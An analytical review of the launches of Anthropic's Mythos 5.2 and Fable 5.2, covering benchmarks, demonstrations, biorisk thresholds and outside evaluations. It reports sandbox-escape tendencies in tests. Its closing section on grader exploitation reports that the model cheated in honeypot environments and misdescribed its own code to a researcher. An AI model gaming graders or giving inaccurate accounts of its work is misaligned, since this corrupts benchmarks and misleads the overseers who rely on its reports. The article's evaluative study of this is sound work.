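Kovacs's headline mentions fewer sandbox escapes. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 was less inclined to break out of one in controlled tests, which describes the model's behaviour rather than its skill at finding flaws. This is welcome in a model with a higher score on CyScenarioBench, but it doesn't mean the model is less able to escape.

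### Protein design

A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, usually another protein. Many drugs work by attaching to a target in the body, so designing binders quickly would be valuable in medicine. *De novo* design means creating a new binder instead of modifying an existing one.

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* explains that this used to take protein engineers months for each target. Specialised machine-learning models can now propose proteins and rank them by how likely they are to bind, but computational experts still typically spend days or weeks running the models and choosing among the results. A general model such as Claude can do much of that work. Laboratory staff then spend weeks more making the proteins and testing whether they bind.

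Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on the launch table's version of the task. The "24 hr" in the row's label is probably the time the model had to work. Anthropic doesn't define the percentage in the table. It could be the share of targets with an acceptable design or an average quality score, and it shouldn't be read as the share of proteins that bound to their targets in a laboratory.

If a program graded the designs by predicted binding, a higher score could partly reflect a better search for the program's mistakes. A model that searches thousands of candidates for the highest predicted score will tend to pick some whose binding the program overestimates. Laboratory tests avoid this problem. Anthropic has laboratory results from a campaign against 15 targets, with the firm Adaptyv Bio among the outside evaluators. That campaign used Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, so its results support the general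 claim that Claude can help design proteins but can't show whether Mythos 5.2 is better at it than Opus 5.5.

The 2.5-point lead over Opus 5.5 is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. On a pass-or-fail test, each model would need about 1,730 attempts for a lead of that size to reach two standard errors. Partial credit would reduce that number, but this result still gives a verified laboratory little reason to pay twice the token price.

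### The exercise with expert teams

Anthropic also tested how much Mythos 5.2 helps specialists with projects that are broader than designing a binder and have less clear goals, so the specialists have to decide which ideas are worth pursuing. The test was part of the company's biological risk assessment, and Mowshowitz quotes the main results from the system card.

Teams had 16 hours to produce a report with the model's help. One scenario was about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and the other was about rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Each scenario had 16 participants. Graders rated the reports on criteria that included the feasibility of the proposed work, and estimated how long it would have taken to reproduce each report without the model.

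The graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days without the model in the Opus 5.5 exercise. The teams had 16 hours, or two working days, so by this estimate Mythos 5.2 made them about 7.5 times as fast. The speedup for Opus 5.5 would be about 4.2 times if that exercise had the same time limit. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

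These are all opinions about what would have happened without Mythos 5.2. A direct measurement would need comparable teams to do the same task without the model. The graders' estimate also depends on the report itself, not just on the model's usefulness. If Mythos 5.2 produced longer reports with more references and calculations, they would take longer to reproduce even if the additions had little value. The rise from 8.4 to 15 days probably reflects a real improvement, but it doesn't mean the model is nearly twice as useful.

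The model helped teams do in two days what might otherwise have taken three weeks, but the feasibility ratings are a good reason for caution. Although a team of bacteriophage experts submitted the report with the highest overall score, no report so far, with this model or earlier ones, has received more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Anthropic attributes much of the weakness to poor judgment, which it calls "subtle yet pervasive". The model overrated the novelty of its ideas, cited research that was only superficially relevant, and misjudged which technical details mattered most. A beginner who needs the model's advice probably won't notice such errors, though an expert may. They also persist across models; in September, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses it had found in Mythos 5.1.

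Some of the poor results may have come from the software and tools through which the teams used the model. The teams reported significant problems with them, which Anthropic says were not necessarily the model's fault. The model might have produced better plans with better tools, so the exercise doesn't show the most it can do.

Anthropic uses this evidence to decide which of its risk thresholds a model has reached. CB-1 covers capabilities related to making known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers capabilities related to making new ones. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks such a modest improvement is unlikely to have been enough to reach CB-2. The low feasibility ratings support that decision much better than the time estimates do, because saving time on an unworkable plan adds little danger.

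Mowshowitz is less confident in the method. He wants Anthropic to say what result would have triggered the higher threshold, and he doubts that this kind of exercise will reveal a sudden jump in ability before it matters. Anthropic could address the first objection by publishing a limit before the next test, such as a feasibility rating that would count as reaching CB-2. The second is harder to address because someone could find a way around the model's weaknesses after its release.

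## Demonstrations and testers' reports

Anthropic says in its launch announcement that, before release, the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, solved two open problems in black-hole physics and designed three working electronic devices. It also showed physical robots controlled by Fable 5.2 and an operating system written by a large team of subagents.

A project like these can prove that something is possible. If a computer accepts a proof, or a device works when somebody switches it on, the model can do that task at least some of the time. A buyer also wants to know how often it would succeed, what a success costs once the failed attempts are counted, and whether a cheaper model would have managed too. One success says very little about the first question. If a model succeeds in all n of its attempts, the lowest success rate consistent with that at the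 usual 95% level is

p = 0.05^(1/n)

After one success, the true success rate could be as low as 5%, and after ten in a row, as low as 74%. These limits hold only if the company reports every attempt, and companies choose what to show on launch day. Some people think Anthropic stages such feats to raise its valuation, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *全球最强模型”又刷新了，但这还是给人用的吗？* (2026). Wanting a higher valuation would be a motive for picking the most impressive projects, but it doesn't affect whether a proof is correct.

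### Fermat's Last Theorem

According to the theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when the exponent n is 3 or more. Pierre de Fermat wrote in 1637 that he had a proof, and Andrew Wiles published the first valid one, which is 129 pages long, in 1995. Wiles's first version, from 1993, contained an error that he repaired with the help of his former student Richard Taylor.

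Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, explains that formalising a proof means writing out every step in a language such as Lean, so that software can check the whole argument down to the basic axioms of mathematics. A formal proof has to include the steps that mathematicians leave for their readers to fill in. The work is therefore closer to a very demanding translation than to discovering a new proof. Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means, so someone has to check that separately.

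Claude had already done this in September, when a researcher and dozens of agents produced the first complete formal proof, using an internal model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Fable 5.1. A program confirmed that the statement they had proved matched the one in Mathlib, the standard library of formal mathematics for Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who was formalising a more modern proof of the theorem, congratulated Anthropic in Xena's *FLT* (2026). He noted that Fermat's was the last theorem outstanding on a well-known list of 100 formalisation challenges. But he thought people could learn a great deal about formalisation from the result and nothing about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. His remark applies at least as well to the November run, which repeated the task.

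In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) calls that run a "toy experiment". The table compares it with the September project. The November figures for tokens and lines follow from Martin's statement that the new team used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof a seventh as long.

| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Fable 5.1 | Early version of Fable 5.2 |
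| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean code | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, a platform for formalising mathematics, and a researcher's direction | A shared database and code repository |

The prompt made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. The team got 60 statements to prove, the theorem and 59 milestones leading to it. It also got the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the September agents had already proved. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, so it couldn't look up the earlier proof. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and log what they had finished, and a grader checked each proof. Nobody guided the mathematics, but the harness sent the lead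 19 automatic reminders of the remaining time, each with encouragement to keep going.

The new team finished about nine times as fast, mostly because it was much larger. A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours make 28,700 agent-hours. The September project would have needed about 109 agents working around the clock to match that, and "dozens" of agents probably means fewer. The drop in token use is better evidence of progress, since adding agents tends to increase it. Some of that reduction must come from the 47 lemmas and from having the route already divided into milestones. Running Fable 5.2 again without the lemmas would show how much they contributed.

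At Fable 5.2's list price, two billion output tokens cost $80,000. The full bill would be higher because it would also include the failed attempts and the large amount of text the agents read. Martin reports that more than half of the team's runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because the single machine they shared ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving each agent its own small virtual machine solved that problem. The equipment, not the model, caused these failures, but a customer who tried something similar would probably run into them too.

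Lean's check makes this the most convincing of the demonstrations, because readers don't have to trust Anthropic's opinion of the result. The demonstration is much less useful for choosing a model, because one run each of Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in the same set-up would be weak evidence of which is better. Even if both had a 50% chance of finishing, one would finish and the other fail half the time. Counting how many of the 60 statements each model proved would give a finer comparison, but the statements build on one another, so a team that gets stuck on an early one may also fail to prove a dozen later ones. A reliable comparison would need several runs per model, at roughly $80,000 per run for Fable.

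### An operating system from an empty folder

Anthropic says more than 1,000 subagents wrote an operating system from an empty folder in eight days. TechRadar mentioned the project in the headline of its article *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*.

An operating system is the software that runs a computer's hardware and shares it among programs. Its parts depend on each other closely, so a mistake in how it manages memory can crash an unrelated program. Getting so many agents to produce parts that fit together is therefore an achievement in coordination, which most coding benchmarks don't test.

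Whether the finished operating system is impressive depends on what it can do. Students write small operating systems in a single university course, while Linux has tens of millions of lines of code and supports an enormous range of hardware. Fable's training data surely included the source code of several existing systems, so the agents didn't necessarily invent the design, even though they started from an empty folder and wrote the files themselves.

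This kind of work has no equivalent of Lean to check it. A system that starts up and runs a few programs has passed a meaningful test, but it may still lose data when the power fails or let one user read another's files. Programmers usually find such faults through years of use. FrontierSWE v2 gives a better idea of how reliably the model builds complex software because it covers 34 large projects with five attempts at each, although those projects are smaller than this one.

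If 1,000 subagents worked for the full eight days and wrote text at the same average rate as in the Fermat run, they would have produced about 13 billion output tokens, which would cost about $535,000 at list price. The actual cost could be far lower, because subagents often finish a small job and stop.

### Two problems about black holes

The physics problems are the only demonstrations in which the model discovered something new. Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) identifies them as the Hawking–Page transition and the modular bootstrap. Both use holography, a correspondence between theories of gravity and theories of particles without gravity. This correspondence sometimes lets physicists learn about black holes from calculations that don't include them.

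The Hawking–Page transition takes place in anti-de Sitter space, a curved space that physicists use as a theoretical model. At low temperature, the space contains a thin gas of particles. Above a certain temperature, a black hole abruptly replaces the gas. In the corresponding particle theory, the same event is deconfinement, in which bound particles become free. According to *Thermal Giant Graviton Expansion* (2026), the black-hole description applies when the particles interact strongly, but if they don't interact, deconfinement happens at a limit called the Hagedorn temperature.

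Claude's problem was about weak interactions, just above zero. The standard approach writes the free energy F in terms of a quantity u that is zero while the particles are bound and grows as they become free:

F(u) = a·u² + b·u⁴

The coefficient a is positive at low temperature and reaches zero at the Hagedorn temperature. If b is positive, u grows smoothly from zero once a has changed sign. If b is negative, u jumps to a large value before a reaches zero, and the transition is abrupt, as it is for the black hole. With no interactions b is exactly zero, so physicists have to do a long, laborious calculation of the effect of weak interactions to find its sign. *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two black-hole problems* (Reed, 2026) connects the problem with a calculation from 2003. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026) reports that a preprint dated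 November 7 gives a quartic coefficient, presumably b.

The modular bootstrap deals with two-dimensional conformal field theories, which correspond to gravity in a world with two dimensions of space and one of time. *The Spectral Edge at Large Central Charge and Black Hole Statistics* (2026) gives its main question: how large can the gap be between the vacuum and the first truly new state? In the language of gravity, the answer limits how heavy the lightest object beyond empty space and its ripples can be. The method uses a symmetry between high and low temperature. If Δ stands for the energies of the states, c for the central charge (roughly, how much the theory contains) and β for the inverse of the temperature, then

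Z(β) = Σ exp(−β(Δ − c/12)) and Z(β) = Z(4π²/β)

Most lists of energies don't satisfy the second equation. If the gap is too large, no list does, so no such theory can exist. Mowshowitz links to Claude's paper on the "spinless" version of the problem, which includes the states' energies but not how they rotate.

It is less clear how much of the work people did. Mowshowitz writes that the model solved one of the two problems "working largely anonymously", presumably a slip for "autonomously". If so, people probably contributed more to the other one. Both problems posed a precise question that specialists already considered worth answering. In the exercise with expert teams, Mythos 5.2 was much weaker at judging which ideas were new or important. The physics results are consistent with this, since they suggest the model can do research-level calculation when given a good question.

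There is also some doubt about which model produced the result. Anthropic credits Fable 5.2, but according to EconoTimes, the November 7 preprint credits only an internal Claude research model and gives no version. That model may have been an early version of Fable 5.2, like the one in the Fermat run. The model on sale, with an ordinary budget, might not have got the same result. Other physicists seem to have said little in public about either solution so far.

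### Electronic devices and physical robots

The three devices are a handheld virtual pet, a speakerphone and a voice-assistant hub. Fable 5.2 designed them, and an outside company, Diode Computers, built working prototypes, according to EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026). The job included choosing the components, laying out the circuit boards and writing the firmware, the software stored in each device.

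Building the devices was a good test, because a board with two wires swapped may not work at all, however plausible the drawing looks, and firmware can't always make up for it. But the number of working devices is hard to interpret without knowing how many Fable designed and how often an engineer sent a design back for correction. Three out of three on the first attempt would be more remarkable than three after twenty revisions, which would be closer to ordinary engineering. All three are also familiar kinds of product, and chip makers publish example circuits for many of their parts. A manufacturer would also need to know about cost, durability and radio interference, which can't be determined from a single working prototype.

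EconoTimes also reports that Fable 5.2 scored 83.5% on BenchCAD 2.1, a result more relevant to designing a speakerphone's case than to designing its circuits.

Anthropic published a robotics video in which, according to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Fable 5.2 gets robots to solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and sketch a robot. The three tasks are difficult in different ways. Short computer programs have solved puzzle cubes for decades, so the hard part is gripping the cube and turning one face without moving the rest. Unscrewing the cap takes enough force to turn it but not so much that the bottle slips. Drawing mostly requires accurate movement over a flat surface.

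The video usefully supplements the RoboDojo score, which comes from a simulator, but it shows only the attempts that somebody chose to film. The ACE-CaP Team's 240 trials on a real robot are better evidence of reliability, even though Opus 5.5, an older and cheaper model, wrote the control programs. Anthropic could make its demonstration much more informative by running each of the three tasks 30 times and publishing the failures.

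### What early testers reported

Anthropic also published statements from companies that had tried the models before release. Franzen cites two of them. Joe Haddad, an engineer at the web-hosting company Vercel, said his team had worked on some projects for weeks with other models, then finished them and got them approved within a few days using Fable 5.2. Matt Lee, a senior staff engineer at Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, compared Fable to an incident commander because it could send faster models to gather information while it coordinated the work.

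Franzen points out that Anthropic selected both testimonials. A tester who saw no improvement would be unlikely to appear on the launch page. Mowshowitz calls such statements "still AI-written", although he finds them more substantial than they used to be.

Haddad's account is the more concrete of the two because it includes a before and an after. But the comparison isn't clean, because Fable 5.2 started with whatever the team had learned and written in the earlier weeks, and the last model to work on a project gets the credit for finishing it. Haddad also doesn't say whether Opus 5.5 was among the other models. If it wasn't, it might have provided some of the improvement at half the token price.

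Lee describes using an expensive model to direct cheaper ones. The Fermat run had a similar structure, with one lead directing 999 helpers, but the helpers ran on the same model as the lead. The run therefore doesn't show whether Fable can direct weaker models equally well, which matters a good deal for the cost.

Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, also had early access but published his own assessment. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he calls the model "almost" a limited form of artificial general intelligence, with important gaps.

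Franzen suggests that a software team could measure how long a change takes to get through review and how often somebody has to redirect the agent. A team that randomly assigned similar jobs to Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 for a month, and recorded both measurements along with the cost, would learn more about which to buy than it could from testimonials.

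## Independent indexes and outside evaluators

Anthropic chose the fourteen tests in its launch table, while outside evaluators choose their own. On the Intelligence Index, the best known of the outside rankings, Fable 5.2 scored 65, the highest of any model. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, also examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 before its release.

### How the Intelligence Index works

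Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index on October 27, 13 days before Fable 5.2 came out. This version is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for a quarter of the score. The details below come from the firm's description of its methods.

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Tasks × attempts | Private |
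|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Write reports, presentations and financial models | 15% | 91 × 1 | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Do routine office work in several programs | 5% | 657 × 1 | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about a long PDF document | 5% | 100 × 5 | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source programs | 15% | 132 × 3 | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks by typing commands | 10% | 66 × 3 | No |
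| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Do scientific research by typing commands | 15% | 70 × 3 | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | 40 × 5 | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions from memory | 15% | 3,000 × 1 | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer exam questions without tools | 10% | 1,000 × 1 | No |

Because of the index's weights, a single task counts much more in some tests than in others. Solving one more research task in Terminal-Bench-Science adds 0.21 points to a model's index score, about 64 times as much as one more correct answer in AA-Omniscience.

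The five private tests make up 60% of the index, and version 5 is the first in which private tests are the majority. Keeping the questions private doesn't fully prevent a developer from training on them, because anyone who tests a model through its developer's service has to send the developer the questions. In June, Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on those terms, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

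### Where Fable 5.2 ranks

Fable 5.2 scored 65 at max effort on Artificial Analysis' index and ranked first among 74 models, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Franzen reported on launch day that Gemini 4 Carbon had 59. In October, Opus 5.5 had 58, GPT-6 Astra had 57, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, had 55. Fable's score comes from version 5.0.1 of the index and the October scores from version 5.0, but both versions use the same nine tests.

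Fable's six-point lead over Carbon is too large to come from chance variation between runs. In the noisiest case, where every attempt at every task is a coin flip between full marks and nothing, the standard error is about 0.85 points for one model's index score and about 1.2 points for the difference between two models, a fifth of Fable's lead. This estimate leaves out AA-Briefcase, which uses Elo scores. Carbon, Opus 5.5 and Astra are too close together to rank with much confidence. A different choice of tasks could also change the scores, and three of the tests have only 40 to 70 tasks each.

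In October, Opus 5.5 led three of the nine tests, Astra led two, and four other models led one each. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from a Chinese developer, was first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, although it was 12 points behind Opus 5.5 on the index. For a buyer with one kind of work in mind, the relevant test is therefore more useful than the average.

### Why 65 is not a decline from 66

Fable 5.1 topped the index in September with 66 points, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). Fable 5 had scored 64.9 in June. With Fable 5.2 at 65, the scores suggest that the three successive Fable models barely differed.

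The results differed a good deal, but the index changed too. For version 5, Artificial Analysis removed three tests, added two difficult ones (FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science), and replaced or revised three others. It also dropped easy questions, such as the 30 of 70 physics questions that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts.

The fair comparison is between the two models on version 5. Artificial Analysis' October announcement doesn't give Fable 5.1's total, but it does name the top three models, and Fable 5.1 isn't one of them. Its score was therefore 55 at most. So

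misleading difference: 65 − 66 = −1

difference on version 5: 65 − (55 or less) = 10 or more

Fable 5.2 gained at least ten points on its predecessor, and seven on Opus 5.5.

### After GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon

The launch table's outside comparisons soon went out of date, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18. Artificial Analysis ranked them second and third on the index, behind Fable 5.2. Both ranked above Carbon, so their scores should lie between 59 and 65, and Fable's lead over the best rival is probably smaller than it was on launch day.

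*Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) still listed Fable 5.2 first, with 65 points, on November 19. No later release appears to have overtaken it by early December.

### What the score cost

Fable 5.2 was the most expensive model in Artificial Analysis' comparison, at $26.54 per task, and one of the slowest, at 44.1 minutes per task. The median time for comparable models was 12.9 minutes.

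| Model, at max effort | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 |
| Fable 5.1 | 55 or less | $13.04 |
| Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 |

Fable 5.2 cost twice as much per task as Fable 5.1, although its token prices were 20% lower. If the mix of input, output and cached text was similar, Fable 5.2 must have used about two and a half times as many tokens. Customers who switch from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 at max effort could therefore see their bills rise.

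Most of these tokens were input that the model read repeatedly. The whole index took 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens. The input alone would have cost $226,400 at the full input price, or $5,660 at the cache-read price. A developer whose software doesn't cache input properly could therefore pay many times more for the same work.

The $26.54 average uses the index's weights, so it mostly reflects long jobs and isn't the price of an ordinary question. It also applies only to max effort, which on FrontierCode 2.0 cost three times as much as xhigh and did no better. A sensible set-up would probably cost much less, although Fable's index score might be lower too.

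At max effort, Fable 5.2 scores seven points more than Opus 5.5 and costs $16.50 more per task, or about $2.36 per extra point. Raising Opus 5.5 from low effort to max increases its score from 35 to 58 and its cost per task from $0.98 to $10.04, or about 39 cents per extra point. GPT-6.1 Sol scores ten points less than Fable 5.2 at about a twentieth of the cost. When a failed attempt does little harm and is easy to spot, several attempts with Sol could be a better use of the money than one with Fable.

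### Repeating tests from the launch table

Four tests in the index have counterparts with nearly the same names in the launch table, and a fifth, HLE-Diamond, is a revised version of the table's Humanity's Last Exam. These five tests make up 60% of the index's weight, so the index is not a completely separate source of evidence. However, Artificial Analysis ran the tests itself, so its results can be used to check Anthropic's figures for the older models.

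On FrontierCode 2.0, Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5.5 at 46% and Astra at 42%, close to the launch table's 45.5% and 42.8%. Artificial Analysis ran both models in its own harness, Stirrup, while the launch-table figures almost certainly come from Cognition's runs, so the harness apparently made little difference to either model's score.

On Terminal-Bench-Science, the two scores for Opus 5.5 are again nearly the same (59% and 58.7%), but Astra has 63% from Artificial Analysis and 68.1% in the launch table. With 70 tasks, a five-point difference could easily be chance. Anthropic's table shows the higher figure for its rival, so Anthropic can't have exaggerated Fable's lead there by picking the lower one.

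The reasoning scores differ more. In the launch table, Fable 5.1 beats Astra by 8.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. On HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 refined questions and allows no tools, Astra beats Fable 5.1, 64% to 60%. This makes it more likely that Fable 5.2's 17-point lead over Astra on Humanity's Last Exam comes largely from better searching or different test conditions rather than better reasoning.

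HLE-Diamond also has separate scores for reasoning and knowledge. Opus 5.5 and Astra both got 78% on the reasoning questions, and nearly all of the difference between them came from the knowledge questions, where Opus got 58% and Astra 50%.

Gemini 4 Argon scored 78% on Artificial Analysis' version of AutomationBench, but the best score in the launch table is 53.9%, by Carbon, a stronger Google model. The launch-table figures almost certainly come from another version of the test, so they are not comparable with those in the index.

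Fable 5.2 also leads AA-3D, a 3D scene test that isn't part of the index. Reviewers pick the better of two scenes without knowing which models made them, according to EconoTimes. Fable leads Opus 5.5 by 69 points, or about three and a half standard errors; Opus's 95% confidence interval is 1174 to 1231. When the test came out in October, Sonnet 5.5 scored 1194, within the margin of error of three other Anthropic and OpenAI models. Fable 5.2 is now well ahead of Sonnet, but the ranking applies only to this kind of task.

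### Wrong guesses on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience tests how much a model knows and whether it admits to not knowing something. The model answers without tools and may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis then calculates two figures:

accuracy = correct answers / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly. A model that always guesses when it doesn't know the answer has a rate of 100%, however much it knows.

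Artificial Analysis' headline figures for Fable 5.2 don't include its hallucination rate. The closest substitute is Fable 5.1, which attempted 93.4% of the questions on the previous version of the test and got 67.2% right, as 24/7 Wall St. reports. Out of 1,000 questions, it would have answered 672 correctly and 262 wrongly, and declined 66. Its hallucination rate was then

262 / (262 + 66) ≈ 80%

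About 28% of Fable 5.1's answers were wrong, not 80%, on questions that Artificial Analysis had chosen for their difficulty. But when the model didn't know an answer, it usually gave one anyway. It had the highest accuracy the firm had measured at the time, and it guessed more often than Opus 5, which attempted 87.8% of the questions.

The index score is weak evidence of whether Fable 5.2 has improved in this respect. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and avoiding wrong guesses for 5%, so a model can lead the index and still guess most of the time when it doesn't know the answer. Cutting the hallucination rate from 80% to 50% would greatly help anyone who relies on the model for facts, but it would add only 1.5 points to the index.

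### How fallback enters outside scores

Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.2 with the default fallback, so the model's score of 65 includes any answers from older Claude models and may slightly understate what the underlying model can do. A tester can instead count blocked tasks as failures.

The choice can greatly change the score on a single test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI scored Fable 5 both ways in June. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the model scored 93.18% with the fallback and ranked second. When Vals AI counted blocked questions as failures, the model scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. Its overall score on the Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. An average can therefore look stable even when a chemist or biologist would find the model almost unusable.

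Long tasks are harder to score, because the switch can come halfway through. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long projects, the safeguards intervened in about 35% of Fable 5's tasks. The model passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over. Blending these with the formula for fallback gives

0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 ≈ 21.0%

The testers reported 22.0%, so the rates probably don't all cover the same set of tasks. The difference is small, but GPT-5.5 scored only two points higher, at 24.0%, so the method of counting affects how close the two models appear.

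Testers may not notice the switch to a fallback model. Claude Code recorded it in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Anthropic can also loosen or tighten the safeguards at any time without releasing a new model, so a score that includes fallback can go out of date.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's version

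The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, is an attempt to solve the problem of changing tests. It doesn't average a fixed list of scores. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and estimates both from the scores of many models on many benchmarks. The expected score is roughly

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests.

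The formula also accounts for benchmarks that have become too easy. With a = 1, a model that improves from D to D + 1 raises its score from 50% to 73%, while one that improves from D + 4 to D + 5 raises its score only from 98.2% to 99.3%. Both improvements count equally in the index, but the first would count more than twenty times as much in a simple average.

Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which METR used to estimate how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so the estimate is more uncertain than the confidence interval alone suggests.

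When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's figures don't show which explanation is right, but if the second is, a Claude model should do somewhat better in ordinary use than a rival model with the same score.

METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. But METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative from the published text. Anthropic said it did this to keep back information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but outsiders can't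 check much of the reasoning.

These estimates are also growth rates for a whole series of models. They support the claim that Anthropic's models have been improving unusually fast, but they don't measure how far Fable 5.2 is ahead of Astra or Carbon.

### METR's tests of Mythos 5.2

METR also examined Mythos 5.2 itself, mainly to find out how much of AI research the model could do. METR (2026) calls it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results can be checked. METR is uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thinks this unlikely.

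The first conclusion rests mainly on the model's strong performance on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and on what Anthropic told METR in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. The speedrun is METR's version, with added constraints, of a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible. It is a good example of a verifiable task because training time and the trained model's measured errors determine the result.

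METR (2026) had ten working days of access to the previous model and received Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks. It ran only a few tests of its own, including the speedrun, a test of conceptual reasoning, and Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Testing on this scale can detect a large improvement, but it can't replace a broad set of independent measurements.

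METR received no payment for evaluating Mythos 5.2. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR approved the final text. This gives some protection against a misleading summary, though less than if Anthropic had had no say in the wording.

METR's observations are from September 23, one day after Opus 5.5 came out and almost seven weeks before the release of Mythos 5.2. An early version of the new model therefore already existed when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Seven weeks of progress can't fully explain the large differences between the two models on tests such as the Remote Labor Index, and a good part of them probably comes from Fable being a different and more expensive kind of model. Anthropic may also have improved the model after METR saw it, so METR's findings could understate the final version's capabilities.

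METR's praise is limited to verifiable tasks. This limit matters because AI research also requires judging new ideas, which Mythos 5.2 did poorly in the exercise with expert teams. For example, researchers must decide which experiment is worth a month of computing time, and a model could choose the wrong thing to train even if it is excellent at making a given training run faster.

Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached a risk threshold called Autonomy Threat Model 2. He points to METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is running at about 1.9 times its earlier speed. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of that acceleration, which would mean AI alone raised the speed to about 1.7 times the earlier rate, but METR describes the 80% figure as substantially uncertain.

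Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Their paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, is a later METR update on publicly available models.

### Exploiting a grader

A model can sometimes pass a test without doing the task. For example, if a program checks only the final number in a file, a model could write the expected number there and skip the calculation. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it inflates a benchmark score when it goes undetected.

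A researcher who writes as peralice tested Fable 5.2 shortly after its release in honeypots, which are environments that deliberately contain a tempting shortcut. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the environments.

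In some runs that the grader had marked as cheating, Fable misdescribed its own solution. The numbers it gave differed only slightly from those in its code, but enough to change what the solution did. At first, peralice believed Fable's explanation and suspected that the grader was faulty. A benchmark's judge could make the same mistake if it relies on the model's description of its work.

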